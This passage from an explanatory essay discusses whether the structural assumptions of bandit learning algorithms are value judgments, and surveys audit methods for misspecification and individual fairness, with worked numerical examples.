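If the clinic has never prescribed B, its logs contain no evidence about B, just as trials of single treatments contain none about an untried combination. IPS would estimate the value of a policy that always prescribes B as 0, while MIPS would estimate it as 0.8, the value of A. To choose between these estimates, the clinic would need evidence from elsewhere, such as B's pharmacology or a small trial.

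## The philosophical debate over whether these assumptions are value judgments

If a clinic has no records of a drug, any prediction of its effects depends on an assumption about how it resembles other drugs. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing such an assumption involves moral or social values. The debate comes from the philosophy of science, where many writers distinguish epistemic values, such as accuracy, which help people find the truth, from non-epistemic ones, such as fairness, safety or profit. According to the value-free ideal, only epistemic values should influence how scientists draw conclusions from evidence. Both defenders and critics of this ideal accept that non-epistemic values influence what scientists choose to study.

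### The argument from underdetermination

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that even an ideal engineer could not build a value-free learning algorithm for real-world use. She starts from underdetermination, which means that any finite set of data is compatible with many generalizations. For example, trials of single treatments are compatible with any effect of combining them. To reach any conclusion, a learner needs rules that do not come from the data, which Johnson calls canons of inductive inference. Her examples include Bayes' rule and the constraints engineers build into machine learning programs, so the structural assumptions of a bandit learner would count too. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, also argues that machine learning needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can draw any inference.

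This shows only that learners need assumptions. A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that engineers should choose them on epistemic grounds, such as Thomas Kuhn's criteria of accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson gives two arguments, both inspired by the philosopher Helen Longino, that nobody can separate such criteria from social values, a separation philosophers call demarcation.

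The justification argument concerns which list of criteria to use for judging theories. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories, while some feminist philosophers favour novelty, because accepted theories have often helped to hide the oppression of women. In Longino's view, preferring consistency in such a context means accepting the status quo, which is as political as the feminists' preference. Similarly, an engineer who picks a simple model has to explain why simplicity matters for the task. Johnson expects the explanation to refer to the program's purpose and setting, which depend on social and political facts.

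According to the constitutive argument, a value that seems epistemic can contain social values. The US drug regulator approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992, after trials that ignored average sex differences in metabolism, and the recommended dose was the same for men and women. Twenty years later, research on driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the right dose. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treats men as the standard case. In bandit theory terms, the feature map included the dose but not the patient's sex.

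The Ambien case supports a weaker conclusion than Johnson draws. The assumption that men and women process the drug alike was false, and trials that compared the sexes could have shown this in 1992. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have had a reason to make the comparison. Social values may well explain why the researchers left it out, but the assumption is still a factual claim about metabolism, not a value judgment.

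### The No Free Lunch theorem as a premise

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, looks for an argument that does not depend on any particular social setting. As she explains in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, critics can respond to examples from politically loaded sciences by saying that values matter only in those sciences, or only because scientists are imperfect. She therefore starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result showing that all learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside their training data when averaged over every possible way those cases could turn out.

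Suppose each of ten treatments either works or fails, and a learner has tried seven, all of which worked. The other three can turn out in eight ways, and each treatment works in four of them. Averaged over the eight, a learner that predicts success for all three is therefore right about 1.5 treatments. A learner that predicts failure for all three has the same average, and so does one that tosses a coin for each.

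Dotan concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't justify preferring one theory over another. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, don't obviously help, because the usual reason for trusting them is that they lead to accurate theories. She argues that non-epistemic values are the natural way to choose between theories.

The weak point is the average, which gives all eight outcomes equal weight. This assumes that each untried treatment works with probability 1/2, whatever happened with the others. A kernel that is zero for every pair of different actions encodes the same assumption, so the supposedly assumption-free average contains a strong structural assumption. The average also depends on how the outcomes are described. Equal weights for "recovers" and "does not recover" make the probability of recovery 1/2, but equal weights for "recovers", "stays ill" and "dies" make it 1/3.

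Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, calls the equal weighting question-begging, but points out that Dotan can do without it. Another version of the theorem says that for every learning algorithm, there is some situation in which it will very probably do badly. The lower bound for unstructured bandits has the same form, since for every algorithm some reward distribution forces regret of order √(KT). Neither result treats all situations as equally likely, and both show that a learner needs assumptions. (The family of theorems also has limits. According to *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), it applies to optimization but only to certain aspects of supervised learning.)

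### Epistemic reasons for choosing an algorithm

In a December 2025 preprint, Sterkenburg accepts that learners need assumptions but argues that Johnson and Dotan are too quick to infer social values from this need. He takes the claim that an algorithm is value-laden to be about the reasons for people's design choices. Following the philosopher Z. B. Ward, he distinguishes motivating reasons, which a person actually acts on, from justifying reasons, which count in favour of the act. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing home company votes to expand healthcare benefits for the elderly. The motivating reason is money, but the politician can cite the need to reduce healthcare inequalities as a justifying reason.

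An engineer's motive for choosing an assumption can also differ from the justification for it. An engineer may pick a linear model because it is quick to compute, although the best argument for it is that the rewards really are additive. Another may sincerely try to describe the domain but have little evidence that the description is right.

Sterkenburg then divides a learning algorithm into a general learning rule and an inductive bias, which is its assumptions about a particular domain. One common rule is to choose the model in a class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the class is simple enough and the examples are independent draws from a single source, a theorem guarantees that with enough data, this rule will very probably find a model almost as accurate as the best in the class. The guarantee holds whatever the source is, so anyone who wants accurate predictions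 of such data has a reason to use the rule. It is also stronger for simpler classes, which gives an epistemic reason to prefer them.

Designers need beliefs about the domain to choose a simple class that contains an accurate model, because the theorem does not identify one. Sterkenburg's example, adapted from the philosopher John Norton, is the principle that every crystalline substance has one characteristic crystal form. Someone who accepts it can infer the form of all samples of a salt from a single sample. A designer who builds such a belief into a model because it seems true has an epistemic motivation. If sceptics are right that no inference beyond the data has an ultimate justification, moral values can't provide one either, since wanting an untried drug to be safe, for example, is no evidence that it is.

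*The Material Theory of Induction* objects even to calling criteria such as simplicity "values." In ordinary use, values are ends that people pursue for their own sake, whereas these criteria are means of getting closer to the truth.

Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that non-epistemic judgments are unavoidable in practice. His example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US mail. Its architecture reflected knowledge about images, for instance that a detector for some shape is probably useful in more than one part of an image. But the training method required a smooth measure of error, so they used squared error instead of counting misread digits. Convenience also influenced how they set the network's initial weights. Evidence did not settle either choice. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with social values such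 as fairness, and he concedes that designing an algorithm is hard to separate from deciding what it is for.

Choices made for convenience can have serious effects, whether or not we call them value judgments. By accepting a default length scale, a designer may decide whether an untried action counts as safe, as in the earlier example with two kernels.

### Similar in what respect?

To use knowledge of a domain, a designer has to say which similarities matter. Johnson notes that "the future will be like the past" is trivially true, because one thing can resemble another in any number of ways. He credits the point to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In 1955, Goodman defined an object as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so assuming that other emeralds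 will resemble them does not settle whether one first examined after that date will be green or blue. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, likewise argues that the uniformity of nature gives a learning program little guidance without further assumptions about which similarities are relevant.

For bandits, a short calculation makes the point exact. Take any reward function f and define the distance between two actions as

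dist(a, a') = |f(a) − f(a')|.

Then f satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1. This works even for the needle in a haystack, where the unrewarding actions are all at distance 0 from each other and at distance 1 from the needle. So for every reward function, there is some distance under which similar actions have similar rewards, and the assumption alone doesn't rule out any reward function. But the designer would need to know the rewards already to construct this distance. The assumption rules out reward functions only when the designer fixes the distance without using the rewards it is supposed to predict.

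Assuming linearity also places no restriction on the reward function until someone chooses the features. If each action has its own feature, every reward function is linear, and trying one action provides no evidence about the others.

Goodman's problem shows that somebody must choose which respects matter when judging similarity, but not that the choice must express social values. A site that wants to predict clicks can use its records to test whether topic or length is the better guide. But when the site decides what readers ought to see, those records can't settle whether a false article and an accurate one on the same topic should count as similar. Designers who define fairness as treating similar people similarly face the same kind of question when they decide which people count as similar.

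### How much evidence is enough

The argument from inductive risk, which Richard Rudner made in 1953, is that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Johnson's example, a program that detects people with 75% accuracy is accurate enough to switch on office lights but not to steer a car. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier decisions, such as which methods to use and how to interpret data.

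Suppose a patient has cancer with probability p, a missed cancer costs M and an unnecessary follow-up examination costs F. The examination has the lower expected cost when

p > F/(F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 1%. Better data can improve the estimate of p but can't determine how M compares with F.

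Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report only probabilities and let others decide what to do, because the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus may be strong enough for a vet treating a monkey but too weak for a doctor treating a child. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that p is the right figure. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of belief is not an act of acceptance. Johnson observes that even if they are right, most machine learning programs do more than report probabilities, because people use them to automate decisions.

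Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that the consequences of error also matter while engineers are building a model. A bank can lose money by rejecting a reliable borrower or by accepting one who defaults. The same data produce different models depending on the costs the bank assigns to these errors during training. Counting all errors equally can produce a useless model when one outcome is rare. If 1% of patients have cancer, a model that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Karaca still considers measuring how well a finished model fits test data a purely epistemic task, but argues that values enter when someone judges whether the fit is good enough for a particular use.

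Jeffrey's defenders could object that Karaca's bank model only accepts or rejects applicants. The bank could instead train a model to predict the probability of default, and use costs only afterwards, when deciding whom to accept. This works well if the model class contains the true probabilities. Misspecification strengthens Karaca's argument, because a model from a class that lacks the true probabilities must be wrong about some borrowers, and the measure of error used in training helps determine which ones.

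### Applying the arguments to bandits

None of these philosophers analyses bandit problems, so applying their arguments to such problems is a matter of interpretation. But the theory makes it possible to separate many of the claims that data could refute from the choices that data can't settle.

Linearity is a factual claim once the features are fixed. If it predicts that the effect of treatments A and B together is the sum of their separate effects, a few trials of the combination could refute it. Those trials may be too dangerous to run, which would make the claim hard to test but still factual.

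Data can also count against a length scale. Suppose two actions at distance 0.2 have noiseless rewards that differ by 0.5. Under a squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and ℓ = 2, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the observed value is about five standard deviations from zero. With ℓ = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.39, so the same observation is not surprising.

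No observation could settle what counts as reward. Suppose one treatment adds two years of life with constant nausea, and another adds one year without it. A clinic could know every effect of both treatments and still not know which has the higher reward. It could ask patients which they prefer, but it would still have to decide whether their preferences should determine the reward, and how to combine them when patients disagree. The clinic can also learn from data which treatments cause fewer than one death per thousand patients, but not whether one per thousand is an acceptable limit.

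The choice between optimism and pessimism also raises the question of who should bear risks. Suppose a known treatment cures 60% of patients and a new one is equally likely to cure 80% or 20%. For simplicity, assume that treating one patient reveals which. The first patient to receive the new treatment has a 50% chance of being cured, 10 percentage points lower than with the known treatment. Each later patient gains 10 points on average, because the cure rate is equally likely to rise to 80% or stay at 60%. With more than one later patient, trying the new treatment increases the expected number of cures. This calculation leaves open whether a doctor may worsen one patient's prospects to improve those of others. Regret theorems assume an answer by adding up all patients' rewards with equal weight.

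This limits how far Sterkenburg's defence of learning rules applies to bandit algorithms. In a linear bandit, the confidence ellipsoid theorem gives a region that probably contains the true weights, so it matters to anyone who wants accurate beliefs. The regret theorem justifies the optimistic choice rule only to someone who wants a high total reward. A bandit algorithm's general learning rule therefore already includes a practical goal, whereas the rule in Sterkenburg's example is meant only for accurate prediction.

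Jeffrey's division of labour also becomes harder to maintain. One part of a bandit algorithm can estimate rewards while another chooses actions, but those choices determine which data the estimates are based on, as in the hiring study.

### Where facts and choices mix

The bound B on a reward function's RKHS norm is a factual claim about the function, but a designer who doesn't know the norm still has to choose a number. As the SafeOpt simulations showed, too low a bound risks unsafe choices and too high a bound can prevent exploration, so the designer has to decide which error is worse. This is Rudner's argument applied to a structural assumption, and it holds even if the designer's only aim is to estimate the norm as honestly as possible.

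The probability of error δ works similarly. Suppose 100 patients have received a treatment, with an average reward of 0.8, and the safety threshold is 0.5. The lower end of the interval from the basic bandit problem is then 0.56 if δ is 0.05 but 0.43 if δ is 0.001, so the treatment counts as safe only under the first setting. If the average stays the same, 154 patients are enough for it to count as safe under both. For an untried treatment, data on other treatments can resolve such a disagreement only if both sides accept the assumption that connects the treatments.

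Values also influence which factual claims people test. A clinic with many drugs may be able to test only a few of the possible pairs. It could reasonably start with pairs that are likely to interact and pairs whose interaction would be especially harmful. Each test result is a fact, but the clinic's priorities affect which facts it learns.

Even if values can't be kept out, some influences may be more acceptable than others. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes Douglas's proposal that values may help set how much evidence is required, but may not serve as direct reasons to accept or reject a claim. On this view, a clinic may demand a wide safety margin because an overdose would be fatal, but a manufacturer may not choose a long length scale to get its drug to pass.

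It can be hard to tell from a learner's behaviour whether its designer followed this rule. Among actions far from all data, lowering a Gaussian process's prior mean by 0.5 excludes the same ones as raising the safety threshold by 0.5, although the first change states a more pessimistic belief and the second a stricter standard. Sterkenburg cites a related thesis by Eric Winsberg, that degrees of belief and values cannot be cleanly separated in practice, even if they are distinct in principle. In this case, the difference shows up as data accumulate. A learner made cautious by a pessimistic prior gradually loses that caution, because the prior mean matters less and less near tried actions, while the higher threshold applies in full everywhere.

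## Ways to audit the assumptions

A structural assumption mixes claims about rewards with choices about what matters, so auditors need more than one method. They can use statistical tests to compare the assumption with the rewards the learner has observed. They can use sensitivity analysis to find which judgments about untried actions would change under a different assumption. Human reviewers can object when a learner treats similar people differently, which is partly a moral question.

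### A test for linearity

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, designed a learner that tests whether rewards are linear before it relies on that assumption.

1. Choose d + 1 actions and try each of them k times.
2. Fit a linear model to the rewards of the first d actions, and compute the confidence interval it implies for the last one.
3. Compute a second interval for the last action from its own k rewards.
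4. If the two intervals overlap, use OFUL, the optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, in all remaining rounds. Otherwise, ignore the features and use UCB, which treats the actions as unrelated.

In the two-treatment example, d is 2, so the test covers A, B and the combination. Additivity implies a reward of 1.1 for the combination. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1/2 and each interval extends two standard errors on either side. If the combination's true reward is −1, two trials of each action are typically enough to separate the intervals. If the true reward is 0.9, the test needs about 146 trials of each, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the true and predicted rewards. Some patients have to receive the combination, so the test can limit but not prevent harm from a bad interaction.

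If rewards are linear, the learner's regret is of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the regret added by testing. The fallback gives regret of order √(KT) if the deviation from linearity is large and affects most actions. Ghosh and colleagues define this condition by picking d + 1 actions at random and predicting the reward of the last from the other d. The prediction must be wrong by at least some fixed amount with probability at least 1 − β. β matters because a learner that wrongly chooses OFUL can lose a fixed amount in every remaining round. If it loses 0.2 per round, a β of 1% can add 2,000 to the expected regret over a million rounds.

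In simulations with 1,000 actions, 20 features and 50 trials of each tested action, the test gave a wrong verdict with probability of about 0.0001. This was an easy case, because the nonlinear rewards deviated from the linear model by more than 2 for every action and the noise had a scale of only 0.1. A more realistic experiment used Yahoo ratings of search results, grouped into 500 actions with 50 features each. The linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and by up to 0.67, compared with an average reward of 1.13. With 70 trials of each tested action, the learner correctly fell back on UCB, but only after 3,570 rounds of testing. With ten trials, the test failed to detect the deviation, so the learner chose OFUL and had high regret.

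### Why one deviating action escapes

A test of d + 1 actions can miss a deviation that affects only one action. With 1,000 actions and 20 features, a random selection of 21 actions includes any particular action only 2.1% of the time. A better test would not solve the problem, because Ghosh and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on all linear problems, up to logarithmic factors, must have regret proportional to T on some problem where a single action deviates from linearity.

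1. Take a linear problem with about √T actions, in which every action but the best has a reward that is lower by nearly 1. Regret of order d√T allows about d√T trials of these worse actions in total. At least one of them therefore gets only about d trials on average, however large T is.
2. Change the reward of that action so that it becomes the best, and leave all others as they were. The learner's data differ from before only in the few rounds when it tries this action. With a probability that does not shrink as T grows, it therefore behaves much as it did in the linear problem.
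3. The learner then keeps choosing the old best action and loses a fixed amount in almost every round.

With a million rounds, 1,001 actions and five features, the first step leaves at least one action with about five trials, ignoring constants. A learner that tried every action often enough to rule out such surprises would lose the advantage of assuming linearity.

Interactions between treatments are easier to find because they usually affect more than one action. A harmful pair among 20 drugs appears in a quarter of the 1,048,576 possible prescriptions. An auditor can use trials of single drugs to predict the reward of one random prescription, then compare the prediction with the observed reward. That prescription has a one in four chance of including the pair. Few doctors would agree to this test, because a random prescription contains ten drugs on average. An interaction that requires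 ten particular drugs is harder to find, since it appears in only one prescription in 1,024. Smoothness is also hard to test, because a narrow peak can lie between the tried actions.

### Tests during learning

A learner can keep checking its model as data arrive, instead of testing it once at the start. But its choices determine which data it gets, and those data can hide the model's errors. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example with two actions and a context x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first action has reward 1 if x is above 0.5 and reward 0 otherwise. The second always has reward 0.5.

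A linear model cannot represent the first action's jump, but its best approximation, −0.25 + 1.5x, exceeds 0.5 exactly when x does, so it leads to the right choice in every context. In a simulation, LinUCB came close to this line after a few hundred rounds, and regret per round fell. LinUCB then chose the first action mostly when x was above 0.5. The data from those choices pulled its fitted line away from the best approximation, and regret per round rose again.

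If all the data came from the best policy, the first action would always have reward 1 and the second always 0.5. Two constant functions would fit these rewards perfectly, so a test of fit would show no error. But a learner that used the fitted model would choose the first action in every context and lose 0.25 per round on average.

*Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles* (Krishnamurthy and Athey, 2021) proposes a test that runs throughout learning. The designer supplies several model classes, ordered from simple to rich, at least one of which must contain the true rewards. After each period of learning, the learner splits the new data in two. It fits two models on one part, one from the simpler classes and one from all the classes, and compares their squared errors on the other part. If the simpler model's error is larger by more than a margin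 that allows for chance, the learner rejects the simpler classes.

The strongest guarantee requires clear misspecification, which means that each wrong class has a positive lower limit on its mean squared error that holds under every policy (rule for choosing actions). The example with the jump violates this condition because the error is zero under the best policy. An additive model of two treatments also violates it if the treatments interact, since a clinic that never gives them together will never see the model fail.

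The test can still work without this condition because the algorithm keeps some probability on every action. If an action's predicted reward is g below the highest, the algorithm chooses it with probability 1/(K + γg), where K is the number of actions and γ grows over time. With two actions, g = 0.5 and γ = 100, this is 1/52. Let D be the complexity of the smallest correct class, measured by a version of the VC dimension. Over T rounds, regret is of order √(KDT) under clear misspecification and D² + √(KDT) without it, up to logarithms. With ten actions and D = 100, the D² term is 10,000, which exceeds √(KDT) only during the first 100,000 rounds.

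The requirement that one class be correct is harder to avoid. If every class omits the same interaction, the simple and rich models can make the same error, and comparing them will not reveal it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a different safeguard that doesn't need a correct model class. Their learner chooses actions uniformly at random in a fraction of rounds and only uses models that fit these random data almost as well as possible. This keeps its estimates close to the best approximation, although a wrong model still adds regret in proportion to T. Random trials are less useful when there are many actions. If 5% of a million rounds are random, each of 1,000 actions gets about 50 random trials, but most of a million actions get none. In a hospital, this safeguard would also mean giving 5% of patients random treatments.

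### The cost of keeping an unstructured alternative

A cautious designer might let the learner use a linear model but always allow for the possibility that the actions are unrelated. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2022), in *On the Complexity of Representation Learning in Contextual Linear Bandits*, show that this precaution removes the long-run benefit of structure.

A learner may have several candidate feature maps, including one that gives every pair of context and action its own feature and so can represent any rewards. Suppose the learner's regret must grow more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds, T, whatever the rewards are. If the noise has variance 1, each action that is worse than the best by Δ then adds at least about 2·log(T)/Δ to regret when T is large. This lower bound is the same as for a learner that assumes no structure, and it holds even if one of the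 other maps is correct and has very few features.

For Δ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 110 trials of each worse action. With 1,000 actions, the total regret is about 55,000.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also describe a case in which testing the maps does not reduce reward in the long run. If exactly one map is correct, and every wrong map makes a detectable error on data from the best policy, the learner can reject the wrong maps while choosing good actions. A news site could use this method to discover that its model is wrong about the articles it shows most often, but could not rely on it to detect an error that affects only articles it rarely shows.

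### Refitting under other structures

The tests above need rewards from actions that the error affects, and evaluation from logs has a similar limit. For an untried action, an auditor can instead check whether the judgment about it depends on one particular assumption. The auditor refits the same data under several structures that a reasonable designer could have chosen, then lists the untried actions for which the judgment changes. The following version is an illustration, not a published standard.

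The clinic has tried treatments A and B 100 times each but has never combined them. One alternative to its additive model adds an interaction feature, which equals 1 for the combination and 0 for each single treatment. Another uses a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, a prior mean of 0 and a noise variance of 1. It places the combination at distance 1 from each single treatment. The ridge parameter and the interval multiplier are both still 1.

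| Structure | A | A and B | Pessimist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.59 ± 0.10 | 1.09 ± 0.14 | A and B |
| Additive with interaction feature | 0.59 ± 0.10 | 1.09 ± 1.01 | A |
| Squared exponential kernel | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.48 ± 0.68 | A |

Adding the interaction feature leaves the combination's estimate at 1.09, because the data contain no evidence about the interaction and the ridge parameter sets the interaction's weight to 0. But the interval becomes seven times as wide. This lowers the combination's pessimistic score from 0.95 to 0.08, below A's 0.49, so the pessimistic learner returns to the single treatment. An optimistic learner would try the combination under all three structures.

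No test of fit on the 200 trials could choose between the first two models, because the interaction feature was 0 every time.

An auditor can also calculate how strong an assumption must be to change the choice. A ridge parameter of 1 amounts to assuming that the unknown interaction has a standard deviation of 1. If the designer assumes a standard deviation below about 0.58, the pessimist chooses the combination again. A pharmacologist may be able to judge whether interactions of that size are plausible, whereas the original choice between two feature maps might have gone unnoticed.

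The refit can't show whether the combination is safe. Even the wider interval, from 0.08 to 2.10, excludes a reward of −1. All the alternatives could also share an error, for instance if none of them accounts for the time between the two treatments.

Choosing the alternatives also requires judgment. If the auditor adds a feature for each of the 190 pairs among 20 drugs, and the clinic has tried each drug 100 times on its own, the half-width for prescribing all 20 rises from 0.44 to about 13.8. This is a reasonable warning about a prescription that an additive model may rank first. But if the auditor gives every combination its own interaction feature, every untried combination becomes very uncertain and the list no longer helps to set priorities. With millions of actions, the auditor can reasonably start with those the learner is about to choose.

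Several structures often fit the same data. Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits*, built seven feature maps of different sizes that closely reproduced one model of users' joke ratings. Their algorithm fits every map to all the data, so comparing the maps requires no extra trials. For each action, it uses the map with the lowest upper confidence bound, which is valid because Papini and colleagues assume that all the maps are correct. An auditor who suspects that some are wrong should look at the whole range of the maps' predictions.

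### Swapping names for a language model

When a language model supplies the structure, the auditor may have no feature map to edit, but can still change the names of the actions. The auditor can swap the names of two actions, keep each action's reward history fixed and ask the model to choose again. If its choice follows the name instead of the rewards, the model is giving the name more weight than the evidence. The semantic bandit experiments used swaps like this to measure how far names could mislead a model.

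An untried action has no reward data, so the auditor can test how much the model relies on the action's name by replacing it with a random string. Suppose a model chooses an untried drug in 18 of 20 runs when given the drug's name, but in only 5 of 20 when given a random string. Most of its preference then comes from what it associates with the name. Those associations may come from sound pharmacological knowledge, a misleading brand name or an error in the training data, and the auditor can't tell which from the swap alone. To find out, the clinic would have to ask for the model's reasons and check them against other sources, or test the drug.

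### Similar treatment for similar people

None of these methods can settle which similarities ought to matter, for example whether a bank should treat otherwise similar applicants differently because of their postcodes. Individual fairness addresses such questions by requiring a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly. Fleisher, in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, credits the formal version to Dwork and colleagues (2012). If p(x) is the probability that person x receives a favourable decision, then for any two people,

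|p(x) − p(x')| ≤ dist(x, x').

The similarity metric, dist, gives a small distance between two people who are similar in the respects that matter for the decision. The inequality looks like the Lipschitz condition from smooth bandits, but it restricts the learner's decisions instead of the rewards.

In Fleisher's example, two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and attended the same school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If family wealth should not matter, the distance between them is about 0.01. An algorithm that scores the wealthier applicant 0.9 and the other 0.7 violates the condition, because the 0.2 difference in scores exceeds that distance. This finding depends on the moral judgment that wealth is irrelevant to admission.

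### Learning from an auditor's objections

Few people could write down a numerical distance for every pair of applicants. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) therefore assumes only that an auditor can recognise unfair treatment. In each round, k applicants arrive and the learner sets the probability of selecting each one. The auditor then flags every pair whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between the two applicants, without saying by how much.

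The learner estimates the distance for each pair and chooses the probabilities that maximize expected reward, subject to each pair's probabilities differing by no more than the estimated distance. Suppose two applicants have expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and their true distance is 0.1, but the learner estimates 0.3. It selects them with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, and the auditor flags the pair, which shows that the estimate was too high. With the correct distance, the probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.45. If the estimate limits the learner's choice and the auditor does not flag the pair, the estimate was not too high.

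Gillen and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in d features and that the distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which is ordinary distance after a linear transformation of the features. The squared distance is then linear in d² unknown numbers, which the learner can estimate from the objections. For a fixed ε, the number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is of order k²d²·log(d/ε), however long the learner runs. To get regret of order √T, the learner sets ε to about 1/T, so the number of violations grows logarithmically with T. With k = 5 people per round, d = 10 features and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that number is about 40,000, ignoring constants.

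Regret here is measured against the best fair policy. In the example with two applicants, the fair probabilities give an expected reward of 0.71 instead of 0.8, but this loss does not count as regret. The fairness condition also applies only within a round, so two similar applicants who arrive on different days may have very different chances of selection without violating it. Gillen and colleagues defend this restriction because they want the learner to improve over time without being bound by its early choices. They also say applying the condition across rounds can make it impossible to keep both regret and violations low.

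### From one auditor to a panel

People's judgments of similarity may not fit a Mahalanobis distance, or any metric. For instance, someone may consider A similar to B and B similar to C, but A very different from C. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) requires only that the distance be symmetric and never negative, and allows it to change between rounds. The auditor has to report only one unfair pair per round, if there is one. For a learner that classifies people over T rounds, both regret and the number of rounds with violations are of order √T, up to logarithmic and other factors. However, this learner receives everyone's true outcome after each round, including the outcomes of people it rejected.

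A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) extends the method to this case and replaces the single auditor with a panel. A pair of people counts as a violation if at least a share γ of the panel objects to how the two are treated. With five auditors, one objection is enough when γ is 0.2, and all five must object when γ is 1. Each reported pair adds a penalty to the learner's objective, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two people's probabilities. The auditors' task is the same for every γ, so a designer can use one set of objections to compare several thresholds.

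*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows any rule for combining the auditors' judgments as long as an additional objection never cancels a violation. This excludes a rule that counts a violation only when exactly one auditor objects. The table gives the resulting orders of growth and their values for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| Outcomes the learner sees | Regret | Rounds with violations |
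|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | √T = 1,000 | T^(3/4) ≈ 31,600 |
| Only those of people it accepts | T^(2/3) = 10,000 | T^(5/6) = 100,000 |

The designer can reduce the number of violations by accepting more regret. For instance, when the learner sees everyone's outcome, regret can be of order T^(3/4) and violations of order T^(5/8), or about 5,600 violations when T is one million. If auditors report only differences that exceed the permitted distance by more than α, each round requires about 1/α² calls to an optimisation program, whereas earlier algorithms needed T calls per round.

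### Biased judges of similarity

In all these theorems, a violation is whatever the auditor or panel objects to, so by definition the auditors can't be wrong. Fleisher argues that people have systematic implicit biases, which a learner would copy from their judgments. An auditor who undervalues applicants from a minority group may see no unfairness when the learner does the same.

Bechavod and Roth reply that a well-chosen panel can reduce the effect of one person's bias. Whether it does depends on how often the members make the same errors. Suppose each of five auditors misses a real violation 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of them notice it 84% of the time, and at least one notices it 99.8% of the time. If a shared bias makes them all miss the same violations, the panel notices a violation 70% of the time, however many members must flag it. A conference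 poster, *What's fair about individual fairness*, likewise argues that adding respondents to a survey of similarity judgments will not remove a systematic bias.

Letting any auditor veto a decision would also block many fair ones. If each of the five independently objects to 10% of fair decisions, 41% of those decisions will draw at least one objection, but fewer than 1% will draw objections from a majority. A better way to deal with a shared bias is to choose auditors with different backgrounds and to compare selection and error rates between groups, since these comparisons do not depend on the auditors' sense of similarity. Fleisher likewise recommends using individual fairness as one tool among several.

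Fleisher also objects that similar treatment isn't enough for fairness. An admissions system that rejects everyone treats all applicants alike, but those who could have succeeded at college can reasonably complain. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that every failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence, such as a pair of similar people with very different chances. Universal rejection produces no such pair.

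The same gap limits how well auditors can detect omitted features, because individual fairness never requires a learner to treat different cases differently. If a news site's features leave out accuracy, its learner may give a false article and an accurate one the same probability, and an auditor who looks only for unequal treatment will find nothing to flag. To catch the omission, the auditor would also need to be able to object to equal treatment.

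Fleisher also argues that individual fairness can't define fairness, because people need moral judgments to decide which similarities are relevant. This is less of a problem for an audit, whose purpose can be to make those judgments explicit. A final objection is that some values may have no common scale, which would make a single numerical distance impossible. The metric-free methods only partly avoid this problem, since they still assume that the auditor's objections depend on some number for each pair.

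### The audits compared

| Audit | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity test at the start | Repeated trials of d + 1 actions | Large deviations that affect most actions | A deviation in one action outside the sample |
| Misspecification test during learning | One correct class and sufficiently varied data | Errors of simple classes on actions the learner still chooses | Errors on avoided actions, and features missing from every class |
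| Permanent unstructured alternative | Repeated trials of every action | Any deviation, eventually | Harm from the trials themselves |
| Refitting under other structures | A list of defensible alternatives | Untried actions whose verdict depends on the structure | Errors that all the alternatives share |
| Name swapping | The ability to rerun the language model | Choices that depend on names | Whether that dependence is justified |
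| Fairness auditor or panel | People who can recognise unfair pairs | Unequal treatment of people the auditors consider similar | Shared biases, and cases that the learner wrongly treats alike |
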